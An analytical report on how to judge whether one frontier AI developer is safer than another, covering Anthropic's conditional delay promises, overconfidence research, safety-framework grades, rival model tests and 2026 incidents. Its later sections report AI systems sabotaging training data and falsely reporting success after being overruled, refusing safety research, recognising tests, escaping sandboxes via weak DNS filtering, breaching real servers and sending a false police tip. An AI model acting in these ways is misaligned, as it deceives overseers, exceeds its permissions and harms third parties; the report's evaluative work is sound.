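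| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Leading:** it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| **Matching:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
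| **Catching up on a safeguard:** it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix became much more relevant in November 2026, when, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the company is heading. But the promise about leading covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so whether it now has to delay may depend mainly on how close it thinks its competitors are.

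Suppose every frontier developer adopted Appendix A and each believed another was close behind. None would have clear evidence of a safe lead, so the promise about leading would not make any of them wait, even if one company was a year ahead and didn't know it.

Clear evidence of a lead also becomes harder to get as the field grows. If a company is 90% sure that its only rival is far behind, it may decide that is clear enough. If it has five rivals and is 90% sure about each one independently, the chance that all of them are far behind is 59%. With ten rivals, it is 35%. Each new entrant, even a careful one, therefore gives the leader another reason to think it can't wait.

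The promise about matching would then be the only one that could make anyone delay. Suppose, for example, that three developers are each about to build a highly capable model and know everything about one another's safeguards.

| Developers with strong safeguards | Who has to delay under the matching promise |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody |
| One | Nobody, because each weak developer has another weak rival |
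| Two | The weak one |
| All three | Nobody, as long as each keeps up with the others |

A developer with weak safeguards has to delay only if all its competitors have strong ones. In a field of ten, the promise wouldn't affect the tenth developer until the other nine had strong safeguards. Until the tenth caught up, the promise wouldn't require the other nine to keep their safeguards strong either, since each would still have a competitor with weak ones.

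The rules therefore help keep developers careful if they all already are, but allow them to stay careless if several are. The example also assumes that the three developers know everything about one another, which real companies don't. Even if all three had excellent safeguards, each could doubt the other two and conclude that the promise didn't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen.

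Its promise to copy better safeguards faces fewer obstacles, because one careful competitor is enough to trigger it. Williams and Freund thought it was a valuable addition that other companies should imitate. If they did, a cheap improvement by any developer could spread to all of them. But the more expensive a safeguard is, the more companies need assurance that their rivals will pay for it too.

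Anthropic can fairly reply that rivals usually begin to cooperate by making conditional promises. Hassabis and Amodei had both indicated in January that they might accept a pause if everyone joined it, and Appendix A makes part of that idea a written rule. A company may be more likely to keep such a promise than an unconditional promise to pause, because it can do so without risking its survival on what the others do. Anthropic also hopes that developers will invest in ways to show one another that they are careful, which would make the promises apply more often.

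The rules would work much better if somebody else decided when they applied. An outside body with access to every developer could tell the leader that it was a year ahead, or tell each of ten cautious companies that the other nine were cautious too. Anthropic's policy recommends something close to this, with third parties deciding which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Appendix A does not require a company to hold back if it believes a less careful rival is close behind, so any restraint would be voluntary.

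## What evidence would show that one developer is safer than another?

Anthropic's conditional promises depend on what it believes about its rivals, and so does the case for founding a company to compete with them. Anyone who relies on such a belief has to show that, at the same level of capability, the company is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the developers it displaces or outpaces. The difference also has to be large enough to outweigh any effect the company's presence has on the race. The burden of proof falls on the company because it exposes other people to a risk and holds most of the evidence. Critics who only ask for that evidence don't have to prove anything, but those who say that a company has made the world more dangerous have to prove that too.

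Suppose a newcomer has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of displacing a rival that would have had a 10% chance of causing one. On average, the newcomer removes five percentage points of risk and adds four, so the world is slightly safer. But if its arrival also makes the remaining developers hurry enough to add two points, the world is more dangerous, even though the newcomer is less than half as dangerous as the rival. The company therefore has to establish how risky it is, how likely it is to displace a more dangerous rival, and how much risk it adds by making other developers hurry.

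| What the company has to establish | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Its models behave more safely than equally capable rival models | The same tests, which the same people run on both |
| Its safeguards are harder to defeat | Outsiders' attacks on both companies' safeguards |
| It stays careful when care is expensive | Past decisions that cost it money or position |
| It would stay careful even if its leaders changed their minds | People who can stop it, and who have done so |
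| It replaces something worse, and doesn't speed up the rest too much | Where its customers, staff and money would otherwise have gone, and how rivals' plans changed |

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, wrote that Anthropic had never published the analysis they wanted, a numerical estimate of the risk it was causing weighed against the risk it expected to remove. Anthropic's later defence of its work, in the August 2026 Risk Report, would need such figures too, even if they were rough. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest calculation would show an unacceptable risk, but they haven't done the calculation themselves.

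### Why a founder's own judgement is weak evidence

People tend to think they are better than most others. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank their driving against the other participants'. Among those who ranked their safety, 77% of the Swedes and 88% of the Americans put themselves above the median, though at most half of any group can be above it. Half of the Americans thought they were among the safest fifth. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans. On the scales closest to Svenson's, more than 90% considered themselves safer than the median driver in their state.

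The effect goes well beyond driving. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 124 articles covering more than 950,000 people and found the effect to be robust, and larger for personality traits than for abilities. The paper also cites research in which people's ratings of their own ability correlated at only 0.29 with their measured performance, where 1 would be a perfect match.

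Founders mostly claim to be more responsible than their rivals, and people flatter themselves most about moral qualities. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016), participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits. On a seven-point scale, they gave themselves 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3, yet they rated themselves less sociable than average. Tappin and McKay found that nearly everyone inflated their own morality, even after allowing for the fact that it can be reasonable to give strangers a cautious, middling score. They point out that moral traits are desirable, vague and hard to check. The same is true of being a responsible AI developer.

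Feeling morally superior is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reports that some studies found no link between the feeling and how people act, while others found that it makes them more helpful. According to Zell and colleagues, more people predict that they would do the right thing in a situation than do it when the situation arises.

Later work has cast doubt on what the driving studies prove. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* points out that a few drivers have most of the accidents, so between 70% and 90% of drivers can be safer than the mean. This doesn't explain Svenson's result, because his drivers compared themselves by rank. Benoît and Dubra raised a more serious objection in *Overconfidence?* (2007) and published it in full as *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011).

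Suppose a third of drivers never crash, a third have a 40% chance of crashing in a given period, and a third have an 80% chance. At first, no driver knows which group they are in. By the end of the period, 60% of drivers haven't crashed, and each of them can work out that they have a five in nine chance of being in the best third. So 60% rank themselves above average without making a mistake.

This defence doesn't apply to founders. It works for drivers because some crash and others don't, but no frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe. A clean record may give each developer reason to think it is safer than it first believed, but not that it is safer than its rivals, because their records are equally clean.

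Experiments that avoid the objection have sometimes found real overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, asked 74 students for the probability that they would score in the top half on a quiz. Accurate answers would have averaged about 50%, but the students' answers averaged 67%. Students with a perfect score on the practice questions were right about their chances. Those who had got three or four out of five also expected roughly a 70% chance of success, but only about 40% of them succeeded. However, the stakes were small, and some students may simply have enjoyed betting on themselves.

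By the same reasoning, if developers in many groups of five each estimated their chance of being the safest in their group, accurate estimates would average 20%. In a single group, all five could reasonably give a higher figure if each had encouraging private information. Benoît and Dubra accordingly hold that two firms can both reasonably think they are probably the more skilful one. But those beliefs are harder to justify once each firm learns what the other thinks.

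### When equally informed rivals disagree

Philosophers call this problem peer disagreement. In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Many philosophers think both should become less confident, because neither has any reason beyond the disagreement itself to think the other made the mistake.

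Five equally informed developers who each judge themselves the safest are in the same position as the friends. Being wrong feels the same as being right, so a founder can't dismiss the others as reckless based on the judgement they dispute. She needs an independent reason to trust her judgement more than theirs.

Some philosophers reply that a person who has reasoned correctly may keep her view, since another person's error doesn't weaken good evidence. But this helps the founder only if she can tell that she is the one who reasoned correctly. She may also claim to be better informed because she knows her own company far better than her rivals do, but they have the same advantage with theirs, so this gives her little reason to prefer her own comparison. Amodei had a stronger claim to be better informed when he left OpenAI in 2020, though his knowledge of the company has been going out of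 date since then.

When five founders disagree about whose company is safest, each needs evidence that would persuade somebody who works for none of the five companies. They don't all have to put their own chance of being the safest at 20%. Critics who are certain that a company is reckless should also become less certain when equally well-informed people disagree.

### Testing both companies

A fair test compares models of similar capability, including those a company uses only internally, and gives both companies' models the same tools and number of attempts. Testers should also decide in advance what counts as a win, since a company that picks from fifty tests afterwards can usually find a few where it did best.

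A good test result can be misleading. Collman and colleagues stress that a test shows the least a model can do, and later users may get more out of it. A capable model might also perform badly on purpose, or behave well because it recognises the test. Suppose Model A misbehaves in 5% of real situations but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in only 1% of tests. Model B misbehaves in 3% of real situations and never recognises a test, so it also misbehaves in 3% of tests. Model A would then misbehave a third as often as Model B in testing, despite misbehaving more often in real use.

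Rare failures are hard to detect even in a model that behaves the same way everywhere. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 attempts can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If people use the model five million times a day, that still allows for up to 5,000 failures daily.

Outsiders should also attack both companies' safeguards with the same skill, time and money, and be free to publish what they find. But if we only count the flaws they find, a company can look safer by restricting testing. Suppose one company gives testers full access for three weeks and they find six flaws, while another gives them two days and they find one. The second company may well have more flaws in total.

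Companies' published safety rules are easier to compare than their safeguards, but the rules only describe what a company intends to do. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has separate criteria for whether the rules would keep risk acceptable if the company followed them, whether the company is likely to follow them, and whether outsiders can check. It warns of "safety washing", in which companies make their frameworks sound better than they are. It also proposes an audit by a third party with access to confidential information and key staff. Such an auditor could find out what the company actually does.

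### Caution that a careless company wouldn't copy

A company's decisions are better evidence than its documents if it gives something up by making them, but the sacrifice alone isn't enough. Economists call an act a costly signal if it reveals something about a person or company because others would not find it worth imitating. A sacrifice distinguishes a careful AI developer only if a careless one would lose more than it gained by doing the same.

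Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to any developer, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Act | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who would do it for the reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Letting outsiders test everything and publish the results | $20 million | $300 million | Only the careful company |
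| Delaying a major model for six months | $500 million | $500 million | Neither |

Open testing helps distinguish a careful company from a careless one because testers find more problems in the careless company's models, which it then has to fix or explain to the public. Publishing a safety framework doesn't distinguish them, because it takes so little effort that both do it. A company that delays a model for six months must have some reason other than reputation, but that reason may be concern for safety or a product that isn't ready.

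Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is fairly good evidence of caution, but Anthropic was a small start-up then, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do with tens of billions of dollars of investors' money at stake.

Companies also publicise their sacrifices more than the times they gave in to pressure, so an observer needs a list of every decision where safety and profit conflicted, including those where profit won. Two costly delays are much more impressive out of three such decisions than out of thirty.

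### Rules that hold under pressure

A careful company can become careless when it gets a new chief executive or runs short of money. Governance helps prevent this only if there are people able and willing to stop the company's leaders. It matters who appoints those people, who can dismiss them, what information they receive and who can change the rules.

A board's formal power over management may have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he soon returned as CEO. A board that has never overruled management may be powerless, or management may never have given it cause. Records of disputed decisions would help distinguish these cases, though companies rarely publish them.

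A developer's finances can be easier to check than its resolve. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's original policy promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and that a later version dropped this commitment but kept the promise to pause. A company with enough cash to survive a year without a new model can keep a promise to pause more easily than one that must release a model to pay its bills. But a reserve only makes a pause possible, and the company's leaders can spend it on something else.

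### Whose place does the company take?

Researchers may be able to learn which rivals a company displaces by tracking where its customers go when it suffers a long outage, withdraws from a country or delays a model. Suppose 60 of every 100 customers switch to the most careful rival, 10 switch to the most reckless, and 30 stop using AI for that work. The company would then be taking most of its business from a careful competitor or adding to total AI use, and only the 10 who switched to the most reckless rival would support its claim to be displacing reckless developers.

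Such evidence describes the current market, but the founders' argument depends on what would have happened if the company had never existed. Without it, rivals might have grown more slowly, or someone else might have founded a similar company. Researchers could ask the company's staff what other jobs they were considering when they joined, but staff who worry about AI have a motive to believe that someone worse would have taken their place.

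The effect on the race is even harder to measure because rivals' plans usually become public only through leaks, memoirs and lawsuits, so an honest estimate will have a wide range. If a company thinks it lowered the risk by one to three percentage points by displacing other developers, and raised it by zero to four points by speeding up its rivals, it has not shown that it reduced the risk overall.

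### What the railways ask of a newcomer

A French decree of 2017 requires new metros, tramways and similar systems to be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and everyone else, as existing systems that provide a comparable service. The decree is the current legal form of a rule engineers call GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". Global Railway Review describes the rule as a comparison with an equivalent reference system.

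The French state's technical service for such transport, STRMTG, explains the rule in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). The reference system that a new system must match must have operated for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The new system's designers must also take account of improvements in good practice since engineers built the old one. They can't offset a higher risk of derailment with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians.

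New tramways in France also get no credit for attracting people who would otherwise have travelled by car, which is more dangerous. STRMTG, the French agency that oversees tramway safety, says that allowing this would inevitably make new systems less safe. Founders of AI companies claim this kind of credit when they say that they draw users away from reckless rivals. A slightly less safe tramway might save many lives by getting people out of their cars, but the French rule gives up those gains to stop standards from slipping. AI developers have a weaker case for an exception, since they know much less about which rivals they take users from.

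GAMAB works because people make millions of journeys and some of them get hurt. If existing tramways seriously injure two people in every 10 million journeys, a new one should injure about 10 in 50 million. If it injures 30, something is clearly wrong.

Catastrophes caused by AI leave no such record. A developer with a 1% chance of causing one each year has about a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years. A developer that is ten times as dangerous still has a 59% chance, so five clean years hardly distinguish them. Near-accidents could help, but a company that looks for them and reports them will seem worse than one that doesn't. The two-year requirement is also a problem because developers usually replace a frontier model long before then. The rule would work better for frequent harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, if companies counted them in the same way.

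If no existing system is suitable for comparison, French law requires a new system's designers to analyse its risks directly and show that it meets a safety target fixed beforehand. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies much the same approach to automated road vehicles, which may need a dedicated safety study if nothing comparable exists. By contrast, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly set the total level of risk it would tolerate. The paper suggests starting with a described disaster and a maximum yearly probability, then working out how well safeguards must perform at each level of capability. The probabilities would be uncertain, but outsiders could at least check whether the safeguards met their targets.

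### At the founding and ten years later

A newly founded company has no models to test, so the available evidence consists mainly of the founders' conduct in earlier jobs, the company's legal documents and the terms on which investors provide money. Founders can add a written account of the alternatives they considered and forecasts that could later prove them wrong. People could check Brockman's 2018 forecast about solving AI safety, for example, and it turned out to be wrong.

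Ten years later, outsiders can test the company's models, count its difficult decisions and see which of its rules are still in place. But it is harder to tell what would have happened without the company, because its rivals have hired its staff, copied its methods and responded to its products. The company's leaders and investors also have much more to lose from an unfavourable answer.

The evidence at the founding can therefore justify a trial at most. For a real trial, the founders would have to state which results would end it and let someone else judge the results. Later evidence can show whether the company should continue, but stopping wouldn't undo any acceleration it has already caused.

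### A checklist for any developer

An unanswered question here doesn't prove that a developer is dangerous, but the developer can't count it in its own favour.

1. Which developers does it claim to be safer than, and with respect to which dangers?
2. Have independent testers run the same tests on equally capable models from both sides, and checked whether the models recognised them as tests?
3. Have outsiders attacked both sides' safeguards with equal access and freedom to publish?
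4. When has it paid a price for safety that a careless company wouldn't have paid, and when has it chosen speed instead?
5. Who can stop its leaders, who can replace those people, and have they ever used their power?
6. Where would its customers, staff and money have gone without it?
7. How much has it sped up its rivals, and does the safety it adds outweigh that?
8. What total risk would it refuse to exceed, whatever its rivals did?
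9. What evidence would make it stop, and who would decide?

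## What do the comparisons made so far show?

By December 2026 nobody had published a comparison that answers all nine questions for even two developers. Researchers have graded the companies' policies and run the same tests on rival models, and a series of accidents in 2026 revealed much about how OpenAI and Anthropic behave under pressure. This evidence suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more precautions than Meta and xAI. It is much less useful for ranking the first three, and almost useless for deciding which developer is least likely to cause a catastrophe.

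### Grades for policy and practice

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July. The institute, which published the 2023 letter on pausing AI, collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, the critic of marginal risk. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 points and an F nothing.

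| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

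The other four companies were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France. None scored above 0.9. Small differences between grades mean little, since the institute gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and six of the nine failed. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the three best companies, which earned their higher marks mostly through published research and support for outside researchers. One expert called Anthropic's plan sensible but "entirely inadequate". Another accused the industry of "safety-washing", or promoting products as safer than the alternatives when they hardly differ on the largest risks.

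The governance grades are relevant to whether a company would stay careful if its leaders changed their minds. The experts complained that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell who could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and that xAI's framework gives no one clear authority over such decisions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Meta also had a reasonable policy, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

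The institute had to rely on what companies disclosed and assume it was true. It couldn't assess how well they protect their models against theft, because they rarely say. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. Some indicators have little to do with safety, because a company could do badly on them and still build its models carefully. One is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

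The companies rank in the same order even if we leave out their grades for information sharing. Their averages across the other five letter grades are about 2.4, 2.0, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3. Openness still affects these scores to some extent, because the experts also needed published evidence to grade the other areas.

The marks for current harms have a different weakness. They draw partly on standard safety benchmarks, and *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites earlier research which found that scores on many such benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can look safer because its model is more capable. But ability can't explain all the differences in marks. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which had published a safety framework, both got a C-, while Meta got a D-.

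### Scoring the frameworks alone

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work or have worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, considered only what companies commit to in their frameworks. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

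The scores are low partly because other industries took decades to reach the standard used. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would still score only 51%. That is much higher than any of them scored, though, so most could improve a lot by adopting their rivals' commitments.

Companies received some of their worst scores on the dangers that founders talk about most. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

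Stelling and colleagues treated comparisons with competitors as a weakness. They lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining tolerable risk after the company revised its framework in 2025. The revision let the company justify a release partly by how little risk the release added to what competitors had already created. Like Williams and colleagues, they warned that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

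Their ranking differs from the institute's in places. They put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta describes more precisely how its models could cause a disaster and Google DeepMind leaves more to its own discretion. AI Lab Watch, another ratings project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They ranked the Emirati company G42 third of the twelve, with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

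Even on who can stop a company's leaders, the ranking depends on the criterion. Stelling and colleagues scored the powers that exist on paper, and gave OpenAI 90% and Anthropic 25% for a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. But Anthropic scored 75% for having a separate trust that oversees the company, where OpenAI scored 0%. Which arrangement someone prefers will depend on whether they trust boards or worry that investors control them.

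These scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% was for an earlier version of its policy, which contained a promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute graded the newer policy, and one of its experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges to pause.

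xAI's record illustrates the gap between a promise and its performance. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. The final version, which came out the month after Grok 4, no longer contained them, and Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded the limits in the draft. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards.

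### Testing rivals' models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the most recent published comparison among the tests considered here, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six companies into simulated jobs and looked for serious misbehaviour.

In one simulation, a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. The team is about to train another model in a way that removes some of that model's ability to report on itself. The project leader has overruled the assistant's objection, and the assistant can now do the work, refuse, or interfere. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro substituted a file of zeros for the real data the training program needed. The training appeared to succeed but changed nothing, and Gemini reported that it had gone well. Gemini disclosed the substitution only when the leader asked precise questions.

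The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of twelve models. The table gives the results for the ten American ones.

| Model | Developer | Runs with interference, out of 20 | Runs with secret interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 11 | 0 |
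| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google DeepMind | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 3 | 0 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro excluded, the results show little clear difference between developers. Anthropic's models interfered in anywhere from 2 to 13 of their 20 runs, so a customer's choice of Claude model matters more in this test than the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one model interfered less than Grok 4.3, although xAI had the worst grades of the five companies in the index. With only 20 runs per model, however, Grok's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, and GPT-5.5's from about 18% to 57%.

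Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures as a ranking. They developed the scenario by testing it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different scenario might have triggered the behavior in other models. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. Two of the five researchers work for Anthropic, which published the work, and the most damaging example concerns a competitor. The researchers did publish every transcript, though, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge the outcomes.

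The same model could behave quite differently from one run to the next, so a company could publish whichever run it preferred as typical. In one run of a second simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failed company hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself, and refused only when he wanted it to rewrite board minutes as if the board had approved the payment. In another, it alerted the company's lawyer and then warned the investors, after the founder had told it to stop.

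The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, ran a related test in which four frontier models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It looked for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, partly because they objected to its direction. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but it is awkward for Anthropic, which justifies building frontier models largely by the safety research they make possible. The two Claude models could also distinguish a test from real use when asked to.

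### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The exercise therefore tested how the models themselves behave much more than how hard each company's full protections are to defeat.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. They declined to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best in tests for scheming.

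Anthropic's tests also found that o3 behaved most robustly, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to assist with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. By that account, the type of model mattered more than its developer.

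Each company published results in which its rival's models beat some of its own, so the exercise wasn't just advertising. But OpenAI cautioned against sweeping conclusions. It knew its own models much better than Anthropic's. In one test it reused conversations that its staff had designed to make particular OpenAI models fail, and Claude may have had different weaknesses. In another, an apparent gap between Claude and o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. Both companies have since replaced all of these models several times.

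Around the same time, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tested whether models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports this behaviour in its own o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so none of the three developers could claim to have solved the problem.

### Accidents, pauses and delays in 2026

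In October 2026 OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). The decision followed several incidents. In one, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

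A Chinese newspaper article, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), gives more detail. The agent had been assigned to find information and, after failing to reach a search engine directly, exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached the staff on duty three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and decided to start over instead of resuming the run in which the agent had escaped.

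The 11-day pause is weak evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety, because it was short and even a careless company might stop to fix a flaw that could land it in court. Abandoning a training run is stronger evidence, since OpenAI could have fixed the filter and carried on. This was also OpenAI's second pause in three months, which suggests that it is willing to stop, but also that the first round of repairs was not enough.

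OpenAI gave up more at the end of September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay lasted weeks rather than months. Some of it may have been ordinary quality control, since customers don't want a deceptive model either. Even so, this is among the clearest cases in 2026 of a developer delaying an important product because of a safety test.

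Anthropic had similar trouble with its own agents. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had escaped the test environment, 北京商报 reported. An outside partner had misconfigured the network. Claude models scanned the public internet, entered real companies' servers and uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

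Anthropic disclosed more on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

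The two companies had much the same accident within a few months of each other and settled on much the same remedy. OpenAI caught its September escape far more quickly than Anthropic caught the false tip. But one accident happened during training and the other during testing, and a single case from each company isn't enough to show which monitors its models better.

Anthropic made a different kind of sacrifice. According to the Future of Life Institute, it lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have refused. Journalists later asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the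 final decision, but that he didn't know how the military had used the system.

### Harms that have already happened

xAI's record is the worst of the five on ordinary harms. The institute's experts cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale and digitally undressed real people, including minors. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, which also failed to return the institute's questionnaire for the first time. In overall rank xAI fell from fourth in the previous index to seventh.

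Other developers have serious cases against them too. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves, and a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. The claims in a lawsuit are unproven until a court decides them. A company with more users will also tend to be sued more often, so a fair comparison would count incidents per million users.

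These harms matter in themselves, but they are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A company that lets its chatbot undress people in images for profit may well be careless about other things, but a company whose chatbot is polite has not necessarily worked out how to keep control of a system smarter than its staff.

### Who is able to check

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

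Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk from automated AI research as low. In a separate review, METR wrote that the report had understated how much progress was speeding up. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider look closely enough to correct it in public, which few developers have done. The correction also concerns one of the judgements that matter most to the company's case.

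Readers can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and a company worried about a race should try not to speed it up. But any company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence. The public has to trust METR that the evidence supports its estimate, and trust Anthropic that the evidence had to stay secret.

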